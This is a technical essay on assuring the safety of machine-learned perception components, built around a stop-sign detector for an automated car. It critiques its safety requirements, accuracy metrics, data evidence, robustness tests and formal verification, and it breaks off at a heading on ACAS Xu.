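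Fault trees in aviation usually give probabilities to hardware failures but not to software errors. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues for including a learned component in the tree with a failure probability. A model that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input, so it does not fail at random as a worn part does. But its inputs vary, so engineers can define its failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. This seems reasonable, as long as they remember that the figure depends on the environment as well as the model.

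### The detector's safety requirements

Hawkins and Paterson and colleagues arrive at three safety requirements for the stop-sign detector:

- It shall correctly detect a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the probability of reporting one shall be below 1% in each frame.
- It shall place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

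Such requirements need careful wording. In Hawkins's version of the second requirement, the detector shall not report a sign that is absent "with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this would allow false alarms in half of all frames. The 1% limit comes from Paterson and colleagues and is clearly the intended limit in both texts.

The 80 metres should come from the car's speed and brakes, but neither text gives the calculation. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) explain a similar figure in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They assume that a car braking comfortably on a damp road loses 20 km/h each second (about 5.6 m/s²), and conclude that it needs around 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h. Steady braking at that rate takes only 25 metres, so their requirement leaves another 25 metres for reacting. But that rate is far from gentle.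 At about 2 m/s², which another research group uses for comfortable braking, the car would need 69 metres to stop. Reviewers therefore have to check the assumptions behind a distance as well as the distance.

Neither stop-sign text gives the permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles or shows how that number leads to the figure of 95% of frames, so a reader has to test that step separately.

### From missed frames to missed signs

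Suppose that the car approaches at 54 km/h and its camera takes 10 frames a second. It records 20 frames between 80 and 50 metres from the sign, and can then still stop comfortably. Suppose also that the decision component loses the sign if the detector misses it in 10 or more of these frames. If the detector misses 5% of frames and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of losing a sign is

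P = Σ C(20, *i*) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95²⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 10 to 20,

where C(20, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* frames out of 20. The result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, or one sign in 90 million. However, it depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence:

| How the 5% of missed frames are spread | Signs lost |
|---|---|
| Independently over all frames | 1 in 90 million |
| 1% of signs missed in every frame, the other misses independent | 1 in 100 |
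| Every missed frame belongs to a sign that the detector never sees | 1 in 20 |
| In groups of exactly 10 per affected sign | 1 in 10 |

Losses can be worse than under full correlation, because 10 misses are enough to lose a sign and further misses make no difference. The frame requirement therefore guarantees only that the car will lose at most 1 sign in 10, whereas the fault tree allowed 1 in 110. This guarantee also assumes that every sign appears in the same number of frames. In real traffic, a slow approach produces more frames than a fast one, so good results in queues can hide poor results at speed.

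How independent the misses are depends on their cause. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) treats errors due to rain as independent from frame to frame, but not errors due to a reflective car body, which persist as long as the car is in view. Causes of missed stop signs, such as graffiti, a hedge or a low sun, can also last for the whole approach. The true figure is therefore likely to be much closer to the lower rows of the table than to the first row.

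Salay and colleagues also work through an example with measurements. Their detector looks for vehicles in laser scans 10 times a second, and the hazard is a collision with a stopped car ahead. The tracking software drops a car after 9 consecutive misses, and simulation showed that 5 more frames without braking could cause a crash, so they count 14 misses as dangerous. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Because there were so few crowded frames, the upper confidence limit on their miss rate was 11%. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the calculated risk, even though they are rare.

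Their upper bound is about one such crash every 5,000 kilometres. This rate would be unacceptable in a real car, but cautious assumptions, such as a stopped car at every junction, account for part of it. The assumption that misses are independent lowers the estimate, and Salay and colleagues concede that it does not hold for unusual-looking cars.

Pai addresses the same problem with a more complete chain of requirements, for a function that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. An earlier assessment rated a failure of this function as minor because the pilots also watch for signs, and this rating allows one failure per 1,000 flight hours. Pai uses a fault tree and the expected number of signs to convert this limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per taxi operation for the learned component. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it finds it in at least 6. If misses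 are independent across images, the component can meet its limit with a model that misses the sign in up to 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10%.

Pai accepts that successive images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is harmless when writing requirements, as long as nobody relies on it when checking them. This argument is only partly convincing, because a model that misses all 12 images of every tenth sign would meet the 10% requirement but exceed the tolerable rate by a factor of 500. However, Pai also keeps the limit per taxi operation as a separate requirement and asks for tests on realistic, correlated data, which should expose such a model. The stop-sign example needs a similar requirement, such as "the detector shall cause the car to lose no more than 0.9% of signs".

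Another solution is to limit the misses in each sequence of frames. Gauerhof and colleagues require that the detector miss a pedestrian in at most 1 in 5 frames of a sequence. This allows four times as many missed frames as the stop-sign requirement but protects better, because a 20-frame sequence could contain at most 4 misses. No learned detector is likely to meet this limit for every pedestrian, so the requirement would also need to state what share of sequences may fail. Testers would then have to count sequences, which are much scarcer than frames.

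False detections raise the same difficulty. At 10 frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames means 360 an hour. If these errors are isolated, a rule that requires a sign in 11 of 20 frames will remove almost all of them. But if an advertising board looks like a stop sign from every angle, the car may brake each time it passes the board. The requirement should therefore also limit the number of false stops per hour or per mile that remain after filtering.

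### Accuracy metrics

The next step is to restate the safety requirements in terms that model developers use. The detector gives each box a label and a confidence score, and testers compare the boxes with ones people have drawn.

**Intersection over union** (IoU) measures how well two boxes match. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box of 18×18 pixels lies inside a true box of 20×20 pixels, the IoU is 324/400 = 0.81. Testers choose a threshold, often 0.5, above which a prediction counts as correct.

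**Precision** is the share of the detector's reports that are correct. **Recall** is the share of real signs that it finds. If a test set has 1,000 signs and the detector makes 990 reports, of which 950 are correct, precision is 96% and recall is 95%.

Precision and recall usually trade off. If developers accept reports with lower confidence scores, the detector finds more signs but raises more false alarms. **Average precision** summarises this trade-off as the area under a graph of precision against recall across all confidence thresholds. **Mean average precision** (mAP) is the mean of this area over all types of object and, in some versions, over several IoU thresholds. For stop signs alone, it is their average precision.

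Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues replace the three safety requirements with two ML safety requirements. The first is that the detector must achieve a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The second is that it must do so across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

### Whether one score can guarantee three requirements

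A mAP of 0.90 does not guarantee any of the three safety requirements, as simple counterexamples show.

Suppose a detector finds 90% of signs with no false alarms and never finds the rest. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and then drops to 0, so the area under the precision-recall curve is exactly 0.90. That area is high enough for the detector to pass, but it misses the sign in 10% of frames, and the safety requirement allows only 5%.

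A sign detector's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, depends on how common signs are in the test set. Suppose a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate in frames without signs. If half of the test frames contain a sign, its precision is 99%. If only 1 frame in 200 contains one, which is closer to ordinary driving, the same detector's precision is 32%. High precision on a test set full of signs is therefore weak evidence that false alarms will be rare on the road.

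**Position.** The 18-pixel box above would pass most IoU thresholds, but if the car estimates distance from the sign's apparent size, it will place a sign 80 metres away at about 89 metres. To keep the error within 1.2 metres, the box's width must be accurate to within 0.3 pixels, which corresponds to an IoU of about 0.97. Other sensors could supply the distance, but then the position requirement should apply to the detector and those sensors together, not to the detector alone.

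The validation method suggested in both texts does not solve this. It would show that an overlap poor enough to violate the mAP limit also violates the distance limit, but a safety argument depends on the converse, that any detector that violates the distance limit also violates the mAP limit.

The requirement about conditions is also ambiguous. It could mean that the detector must reach 0.90 in each of the 1,728 combinations of the listed levels, or only on average across them. If only the average counts, the detector could miss every severely damaged sign and still pass if such signs made up 5% of the test set.

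Metrics other than mAP can have these problems too. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a safety score that accounts for detection time and whether an object is relevant to a possible collision. But the score is a weighted sum of two parts, so with equal weights, scores of 1.0 and 0.2 give the same total as two scores of 0.6. Any such sum lets a good result in one respect offset a dangerous one in another. A composite score is useful for comparing candidate models that have already passed separate limits, but it should not replace those limits.

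Paterson and colleagues at York write that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. The earlier *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) says requirements should be tied to the outputs that matter for safety, "not just generic performance measures". Salay and colleagues offer a better method. They count only the errors that could contribute to a particular hazard, such as missing the car directly ahead, and count them separately for each driving situation. This takes more work than calculating mAP, but it makes clear where each number fits in the safety argument.

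Paterson and colleagues describe two ways to validate ML safety requirements. Domain experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and see whether it behaves safely. Simulation seems particularly useful here, provided that engineers try clustered errors as well as random ones. Simulating only random misses, at a 5% rate, would make the stop-sign requirement look excellent.

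### Whether the requirements are complete

Even if each requirement is sound, the set may omit something. This is especially serious for machine learning because developers often choose it when they cannot specify the task. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the example of recognising a pedestrian, a category that rules can only partly define and that people also need examples to learn. ISO 26262, however, assumes that a component's safety requirements are complete, so that engineers can trace its behaviour back to the hazards. A training set cannot stand in for complete requirements, since it is always incomplete and may contain few of the rare cases that matter most for safety. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem et al., 2023) also gives missing specifications as a reason why quantified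 guarantees for learned models are unlikely without new design methods.

The most useful reply separates what the component must achieve from how it recognises an object. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that engineers can state the high-level requirements completely and trace them to hazards. For example, they can specify how often the car may miss a pedestrian without defining a pedestrian in pixels. Data requirements and coverage then replace the detailed specification, as in EASA's guidance. The paper would relax the demand for a complete specification only for functions that need the exemption, such as perception, and would let the standard require conventional programming elsewhere. The remaining gap is in the definition of the object and the choice of data.

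Developers can narrow the gap further in two ways. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* proposes deriving an agreed benchmark for a concept such as "pedestrian" and using it to find omissions in the dataset and the model. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) mentions splitting a task into smaller ones. Both are fairly easy to apply to a stop sign, because the law prescribes its shape, colour and wording. Pedestrians are harder because developers have to anticipate variations such as a person in a wheelchair or one carrying a mattress.

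None of this shows that the engineers have thought of every way the component could cause harm. For that purpose, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends HAZOP or a similar analysis, along with checklists and expert review. The short HAZOP table above reveals two omissions in the stop-sign example. The example's three safety requirements address missed, false and misplaced signs, but none limits how long the detector may take to deliver a result or how many objects it may send to the database. Hawkins presents the requirements as examples, not as a full set, but a real safety case would have to set both limits.

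Salay and colleagues also reserve part of the tolerable crash rate for hazards that nobody has identified. They suggest estimating this part from an American classification of the situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles and leaves 0.6% unexplained. An explicit reserve is better than simply claiming that every hazard has been identified. However, the 0.6% figure is weak evidence because it describes human drivers, and an automated system may make mistakes that they seldom make, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign on an advertising board.

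## What evidence is needed about the data?

Labelled images specify much of what the stop-sign detector should do, as detailed requirements do for ordinary software. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues even say that the training data represent the specification.

A reviewer can read a written specification and notice a missing case, but nobody can review tens of thousands of images this way. Developers therefore write requirements for the data and collect evidence that the data meet them. Test data need at least as much care as training data. Bad training data usually produce a bad model, which a good test can expose, but bad test data can hide a model's faults.

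Paterson and colleagues judge data by four criteria: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness.

### Relevance

Data are relevant if they resemble what the component will receive in its system and environment. In the stop-sign example, the images must be sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera, and every sign in them must be one used on UK roads.

The evidence begins with a collection plan, in which engineers decide where, when and with what equipment to record each element of the operational design domain. Kurzidem and colleagues did this for a system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. Their description of the domain gives limits for each element, such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, and states the assumptions behind those limits. Provenance records then show what the team did, including the place, date, weather and camera for each recording.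 They can also reveal accidental patterns in the data. If all the good examples come from daytime and all the bad ones from night, the model may learn to tell them apart by brightness.

The stop-sign data consists of about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign. Hawkins accepts them because the camera that took them has the same resolution as the car's camera and performs comparably. This evidence is incomplete because the check does not mention the camera's position on the vehicle, which the images must also reflect under a footnote to the requirement. German traffic also keeps to the right, so most signs appear on the right of the picture, while most British signs will appear on the left. The developers could compare miss rates for signs on each side to find out whether this matters.

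They also removed images of signs that UK roads don't have. The data then meets the requirement as worded, but it still lacks any British signs that Germany doesn't use. This gap hardly affects a claim about stop signs, since both countries use a red octagon with the word "STOP". A claim about all British signs would need British images.

### Accuracy of the labels

Accuracy mainly concerns the labels and boxes that people add to the images. In the example, each box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. Labellers need written instructions so that they all treat such cases the same way, and Hawkins notes that errors become more likely as the team grows.

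The instructions should also limit the size of the box, because the requirement as worded would accept a box much larger than the sign. If a labeller draws a box even one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall around a 20×20-pixel sign, a perfect detector will score an IoU of only 400/441, or about 0.91. The requirement on the sign's position called for about 0.97, so labels with one-pixel errors are not accurate enough to test whether the detector meets it.

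The evidence in the example is training for the labellers and an audit by random sampling. A reviewer draws labels at random, checks each one against the image and records the errors. If 300 labels contain no errors, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a sample that size from a dataset with 1% wrong labels would contain no errors only 5% of the time. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 error-free labels. It also makes sense to sample distant and half-hidden signs separately, since labellers probably make most of their mistakes on them.

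Software can help people find wrong labels. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this on images of traffic signs with a method called confident learning, which flags labels that contradict a model's confident predictions. A person then checks the flagged images and corrects the wrong labels. The data scientists keep the code, the versions of the data and model, and their conclusion in one document, so that an assessor can repeat the work. This supports the claim that they have reduced label errors as far as is reasonably practicable, but the claim does not cover how many errors remain.

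### How wrong labels limit what a test can measure

The number of remaining label errors matters a great deal when the claimed miss rate is low. Suppose a test set has 100,000 images labelled "stop sign" and 1% of these labels are wrong. Suppose also that the detector misses 0.1% of real stop signs and correctly reports no stop sign in the wrongly labelled images.

| Images labelled "stop sign" | Number | Detector reports a stop sign | Detector reports none |
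|---|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 99,000 | 98,901 | 99 |
| Label wrong | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 98,901 | 1,099 |

The tester counts 1,099 misses, or 1.1%, although only 99 are real. A perfect detector would have had a measured miss rate of 1.0%. Subtracting the label errors does not help unless the tester knows their rate precisely. An audit of 1,000 labels that found 10 errors would leave that rate uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points either way, which is six times the real miss rate.

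The practical solution is to relabel the 1,099 images on which the detector and the labels disagree. This is far less work than relabelling everything, and it would reveal the 99 real misses. However, it cannot reveal a sign that both the labellers and the detector overlooked, because the detector and the labels agree there. If the labellers overlooked another 1,000 stop signs, perhaps behind hedges, and the detector missed 300 of them, the true miss rate would be 399 in 100,000, about four times the corrected figure. To find such signs, the tester needs a source other than the original labels, such as a second team that labels a random sample of the images from scratch, or the highway authority's list of sign locations.

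### Balance between classes

Balance concerns how many samples each class has, which the team can count from the labels. The example requires an equal number for every sign in the UK's traffic sign regulations. The German set averaged about 1,200 images per class, but some classes had far fewer. The team merged the warnings about particular kinds of wildlife into one class and discarded some of the images of speed-limit signs, which were plentiful.

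Merging the deer and wild horse signs into one class narrows the claim, because the detector can now report a wildlife warning but not the kind of animal. This is harmless if the car responds the same way to both animals, which the vehicle's engineers would have to confirm. The merged class also does not meet the requirement, as written, for equal numbers of each sign. It would be more honest to change the requirement and record the reason than to mark it as met.

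Discarding images is safe only if the team does not lose scarce conditions. An image of a speed-limit sign in heavy rain may be worth keeping even if speed-limit signs are common. The team should discard images at random within each condition and log which ones it removed.

Equal numbers of examples in each class are a doubtful goal. A stop sign may need more examples than a parking sign because missing a stop sign is more dangerous. Paterson and colleagues give a better criterion in their general definition, which requires enough examples of each class to meet the safety requirements.

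### Completeness over conditions

In the York method, a dataset is complete if it covers every condition in the robustness requirement, such as rain, glare and damage, for every class. In the example, the developers need images of each viable combination of conditions for each class. The 43 classes and 1,728 combinations make 74,304 pairs of class and combination, so the 52,000 images average 0.7 per pair. Most pairs probably have no images, because cameras on ordinary roads mainly record undamaged signs in fair weather.

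The word "viable" allows the team to exclude some combinations. If the team ruled out direct glare in heavy rain or thick fog, 1,161 combinations would remain, and the average would rise to just over one image per cell. But the sun can shine under the edge of a rain cloud, so each exclusion is a safety judgement that needs its own justification.

The usual evidence is a coverage table. Paterson and colleagues show the first rows of one, where each row is an image and ticks mark its level of rain, fog and glare. Labellers can fill in the table consistently only if the levels are defined, for example "high" fog as visibility below 100 metres. The condition labels need an audit, as the sign labels do.

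Neither stop-sign text gives totals for the combinations of conditions. Both report only that the set had too few images with heavy rain, which is one condition. Totals for single conditions can look sufficient even when combinations are missing, for instance if every rainy image was taken at midday.

A team that cannot fill every cell could make a weaker claim, for example that the data contain every pair of condition levels for each class. There are only 183 such pairs per class, and one image covers 15 of them. This claim would leave out combinations of three conditions, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light, which Hawkins cites as a case that human drivers find particularly hard.

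### What the MLEAP project found

EASA calls a dataset complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, and representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in real inputs. These goals can conflict. One image per cell would be fairly complete but would greatly over-represent rare weather, while a year of ordinary driving might be representative and still lack some cells.

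EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a two-year project in which Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied how applicants could demonstrate such properties. They reviewed more than 80 publications and tried the promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air-traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

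| Method | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check of labels and images | Labels that contradict a model; blurred or repeated images | Three warnings about labels, all false alarms; 143 near-duplicates among 3,659 training images of dents |
| Principal component analysis | How widely the images spread on a two-dimensional plot | Altered copies filled gaps for lightning damage but changed the pattern for dents |
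| Search for uncovered patterns | Combinations of recorded attributes with few examples | Too few recordings of women with certain accents |
| Neuron coverage | Which parts of the network respond to the data | A hint that the lightning data were representative |
| Feature-space measures | Where images lie in the model's internal representation | Inconclusive |

The neuron-coverage results are weaker than they look. The study had three test images of lightning damage and 28 training images, and the team made 20 altered copies of each training image. The copies filled the plot, which the report takes as a sign of better completeness, but they added no new lightning strikes. For the stop-sign detector, the search for uncovered patterns seems the most useful method because it would list the missing combinations of weather and light. It works only if somebody has recorded these attributes for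 each image.

The collision-avoidance task was easier in one respect, because a few numbers with known limits, such as distance and speed, describe every input. The result still depended on expert assumptions. In a trial of a risk-based method, the project set a minimum realistic speed of 30 feet per second. The method then marked the data as inadequate for including intruders with a speed of zero, even though a hovering drone has that speed.

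*MLEAP*, the project's executive summary by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, reports that no method isolated completeness or representativeness and that every method needed careful expert analysis. The full report for EASA advises applicants never to rely on a single method and to combine checks before training with checks that use the trained model. As a first step, it suggests that designers document how they ensured the two properties and why they chose their methods. An assessor can reasonably ask for this documentation today, but not for a standard score that proves a dataset complete.

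### Verification data

In the example, the developers set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing, but people outside the development team create the verification data.

This separation guards against two problems. Developers who can see the verification images may adjust the model to suit them, even unintentionally. Developers may also overlook some conditions, such as stop signs on temporary stands at roadworks, and would then probably leave them out of any test set they make.

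Having separate teams collect the data is not enough if both teams film the same roads. Suppose the German images came from video and each sign appears in 30 frames. The 52,000 images would show only about 1,700 signs, and a random split by image would put nearly every sign in both the development data and the internal test data. A model could then score well by remembering particular signs. Teams can avoid this by splitting the data by sign or by road, and an assessor can check that they did by using lists of recording locations. An access log for the verification data is also useful, because the data become less independent each time developers use the results to improve the model.

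Development data can be balanced to include enough rare cases. Verification data have to show how the detector will perform on the road, so they should follow the operational profile, the probability of each kind of input in real use. For example, suppose a detector misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 10% in fog. If half of the test images are foggy, it will miss 5.5% of the signs in the test. If only 2% of real encounters with signs happen in fog, it will miss about 1.2% on the road.

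Paterson and colleagues also want verification data to over-represent cases that are realistic but difficult. Such cases help find weaknesses but distort an overall rate. The component that Kurzidem and colleagues tested missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, or 25%, on a test set that included hidden and fully covered people. The miss rate on an ordinary working day is probably much lower. A team can keep its difficult cases in a separate set, or report the miss rate for each condition and weight the rates by how often the conditions occur. Weighting requires reliable figures for real use, and the lack of these is one of the major difficulties in judging data, according to the report for EASA.

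### Whether synthetic images predict real performance

The stop-sign team had too few rainy images, so it altered existing ones. It added fog with simple mathematical models and used generative AI for rain and glare, then checked a random sample of the generated images. When the team trains the detector on synthetic rain, tests on real rain can show whether the training helped. But the example also uses altered images in verification, and tests on synthetic rain can only support the claim that the detector copes with synthetic rain. The team then needs a further argument that the detector will also cope with real rain.

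Recent evidence for that connection is encouraging but limited. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares how street-scene models perform on artificially degraded images and on real images taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. It finds a very strong correlation between average performance on the two, although some individual effects match poorly. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same correlation from the same real images, so it adds little independent support. Both papers conclude that researchers do not need to collect real images of these conditions.

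That conclusion may be fair for ranking models, but it is too strong for a safety case, where a requirement with a fixed limit depends on the error rate itself. If three detectors miss 1%, 2% and 3% of signs in synthetic rain and 5%, 10% and 15% in real rain, the correlation is perfect, but the synthetic test understates the miss rate by a factor of five. An average over many effects is also poor evidence about rain in particular.

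*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, uses a more careful procedure. Its developers measured features of real photographs that distinguish rain or snow from clear weather, and required the values for the synthetic versions to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. They state that this checks only appearance, not whether models would rank the same in real weather. The random inspection in the stop-sign example has the same limit, because a synthetic image can look convincing to a person and still be much easier for the detector than an image of real rain.

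A more direct check would be to photograph the same signs in dry weather and in real rain, add synthetic rain to the dry images, and compare the detector's miss rates on the two rainy sets. The team would still need some real images for each condition, but not for all 1,728 combinations. The team should also use different software for the training and verification images. Otherwise the detector may pass the test because it has learned to handle one program's imitation of rain.

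## What evidence shows that the trained model meets its requirements?

Good data make a good model more likely but do not guarantee one, so the safety case also needs evidence about the trained model. Most of this evidence comes from tests, but development records, mathematical proofs and other analyses can support some claims that a test score cannot.

### The development log and the choice of model

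A development log records what the developers decided during training, and why. In the York method, it supports the claims that the type of model, its parameters and the training process are appropriate. *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims* (Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues, 2020) suggests an orderly way to decide what such records should cover. Engineers model the development life cycle, look for points where a dangerous error could enter, and plan a control for each.

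One such point in the stop-sign example is the reuse of an older model. The developers chose YOLO ("you only look once"), a type of detector that others had already used in automated driving, and started from the weights of a detector in an automated truck. Hawkins justifies this by the similarity of the scenes the two vehicles encounter. This similarity is a good reason to expect faster training, but it is weak evidence of safety. A truck's camera usually sits higher than a car's, and some of the truck's training images might also appear in the car's test set. The log should therefore record what data the older model was trained on.

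The developers then trained many candidates and kept those that met both ML safety requirements on the internal test data. From these they picked a "Pareto optimal" model, meaning that no other candidate has fewer misses without more false alarms, or fewer false alarms without more misses. Several candidates can be Pareto optimal, so the developers still have to explain in the log why they preferred one.

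Picking the best of many candidates also inflates its score. The internal test data contain about 240 images of an average class. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true miss rate of 5% and make their errors independently. The best-scoring one would typically miss only 4 or 5 of the 240 images, or about 2%. Real candidates share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but only a test on fresh images removes it.

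### Tests on held-out data

Assessors test the selected model on images that played no part in its development and compare its output with the labels. The result supports the claim that the model meets its requirements on inputs like those in the test set. How strongly it supports the claim depends on how many images the set contains and where they came from.

The second point can matter a great deal. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between programs that prove properties of neural networks. One of its tasks uses compact traffic-sign classifiers trained on German images. The largest classified 96.5% of German test images correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though all the sign types tested also occur in the German set. Its error rate was more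 than three times as high on the Belgian images as on the German ones, and five times as high on the Chinese. Testing on more German images would not have revealed this. The stop-sign detector was also trained on German images, so its verification data need to include British roads.

The test computer can also differ from the one in the car, so Paterson and colleagues include a separate claim that the test platform is representative of the operational one.

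### Results by condition

Assessors can also break the results down by type of sign, weather or light. This is the natural evidence for the requirement that the detector work across all the listed conditions, but small groups produce misleading results by chance. Suppose the detector misses 5% of signs in every one of the 1,728 combinations of conditions, and the assessors have 20 images of each. About 27 combinations would show a miss rate of 20% or more, and about 620 would show no misses at all. A perfect result in such a small group is therefore very weak evidence that the detector works well in those conditions, though a bad result is a good reason to collect more images of them.

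Results for a large group can also mislead. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that measures how well image classifiers perform under haze, blur and changes in contrast. In tests on classifiers for seven speed-limit signs, accuracy for one sign hardly changed however thick the haze became, because the two best models assigned that speed limit to a completely blank image. Their apparent robustness came from a default answer that would be dangerous on a road with a different limit. Assessors can catch this by also counting how often the model reports each sign when that sign is absent.

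### Robustness tests

A robustness test makes an input steadily harder and records when the model fails. DeepCert produces haze by mixing each pixel with a fixed colour:

*x*′ = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*

Here *x* is the original pixel value, *C* is the colour of the haze, and ε is the haze level, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a solid block of colour). For each photograph, the tool tests a level of 0.5, then repeatedly halves the interval that must contain the failure until it is narrower than 0.002.

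Which model performs best can depend on the test conditions. Model 3A was the most accurate on clear photographs, at 98.8% against 98.4% for model 3B, but 3B did better when the haze level was above about 0.7 or the contrast changed. Another model performed fairly well with haze but poorly with contrast changes, so a claim about performance in one condition needs a test in that condition.

In the running example, Hawkins applies DeepCert to fog, which is particularly hard for the car's camera. The selected model, Model 3b, maintains the required mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. The stated aim was to show that the detector finds stop signs in fog as well as a competent human driver, but the example includes no measurements of human drivers.

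The result is probably best treated as a demonstration of the method. In the DeepCert paper, model 3B classifies small, cropped images of speed-limit signs. It doesn't draw bounding boxes, so it has an accuracy score but no detection mAP. Paterson and colleagues also call their version of the haze graph "illustrative".

### What a haze level of 0.5 means on the road

Paterson and colleagues argue that the robustness requirement is met if a haze level of 0.5 is higher than the levels expected in normal operation. To check this, an engineer has to convert the haze level into visibility, and neither stop-sign text gives the conversion.

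A standard approximation makes this possible. In uniform fog, the share of light that travels straight from an object to the camera falls exponentially with distance. Meteorologists define visibility *V* as roughly the distance at which 5% of the light remains. For a sign at distance *d*, this gives

1 − ε = 0.05^(*d*/*V*)

| Distance to the sign | Visibility that gives a haze level of 0.5 | Haze level when visibility is 100 m |
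|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 346 m | 0.91 |
| 50 m | 216 m | 0.78 |
| 20 m | 86 m | 0.45 |

The same haze level can therefore mean light fog or dense fog, depending on how far away the sign is. If visibility is 100 metres, a detector that works up to a level of 0.5 is reliable only within about 23 metres of the sign, but the safety requirement is detection at 80 metres. The calculation assumes clear original photographs, daylight, and pixel values proportional to light, so a real project should check it against photographs taken in measured fog. The project could then state a useful limit, such as a maximum speed for each visibility.

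### What a verifier proves

Testing checks a finite number of inputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a defined set. The most common property is **local robustness**. A classifier *f* is locally robust at an input *x*, with radius *r*, if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ such that ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ *r*

The expression ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value. With a radius of 1/255, each colour value can move up or down by one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Even a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 such values, which allows more than 10^1,400 different images, and the verifier proves that none of them changes the answer.

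A verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin, which is the score of the current answer minus the highest score of any other. If the bound is above zero, no allowed change to the input can alter the answer. For example, suppose the margin is 0.15 + *h*₁ − *h*₂, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are two neurons that both output max(0, *x*), and *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The true margin is always 0.15, because the two neurons always have the same output. But a simple verifier that bounds each neuron separately has to allow for *h*₁ = 0.4 and *h*₂ = 0.6, so its lower bound is −0.05, which doesn't prove that the answer stays the same. If it splits the range at 0.5, the lower bound in each half is 0.05, which does prove it.

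Engineers call this "branch and bound". According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools now combine it with tighter linear bounds and run it on graphics processors. The number of pieces can double with each round of splitting, so large problems take a long time. A verifier can prove the property, find a counterexample, or reach its time limit without an answer, which is not evidence for or against the property.

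### Why local robustness is different from being correct in fog

Fog changes an image far more than these proofs cover. White haze at a level of 0.01 moves a black pixel by about 2.5 steps, so a proof with a radius of one step covers haze only up to about 0.004. Most of the images the proof covers contain patterns of tiny changes that fog would never produce.

The proof of robustness also covers only one photograph, and it doesn't show that the network labels that photograph correctly. For example, a network that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly robust because its answer never changes, even when it is wrong.

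Nor is local robustness a reliable substitute for a haze test when choosing between models. Paterson, Wu and colleagues measured the smallest change of each kind that made two simple classifiers fail:

| Photograph | Pixel radius, model 1A | Pixel radius, model 1B | Haze level, model 1A | Haze level, model 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| No. 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
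| No. 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |

For photograph 4, model 1B is three times as robust by pixel radius but fails in thinner haze.

A verifier can analyse the effect of haze directly if engineers give it the haze formula and let ε vary. DeepCert does this with a verifier called Marabou. On 30 traffic-sign photographs, Marabou and testing gave the same failure levels for both models. On a set of everyday objects, Paterson, Wu and colleagues found a photograph of a truck for which the two methods gave different results. Testing put the first failure at a level of 0.365, but Marabou found one at 0.0723, where the model classified the truck as a car. The model was correct again at 0.18, then failed again at 0.365. Testing missed the earlier failure because it tried 0.5, then 0.25, then higher levels, and never went below 0.25.

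Proof has an advantage over testing, but this proof covers only one photograph and one formula for haze. The traffic-sign proofs also covered only the two simplest models, which were 82% and 85% accurate on clear images, while the 98% accurate models were only tested. Paterson and colleagues therefore require two further claims alongside any proof: that the formal property captures the intent of the safety requirement, and that the mathematical model represents the real network and its environment.

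### ACAS Xu

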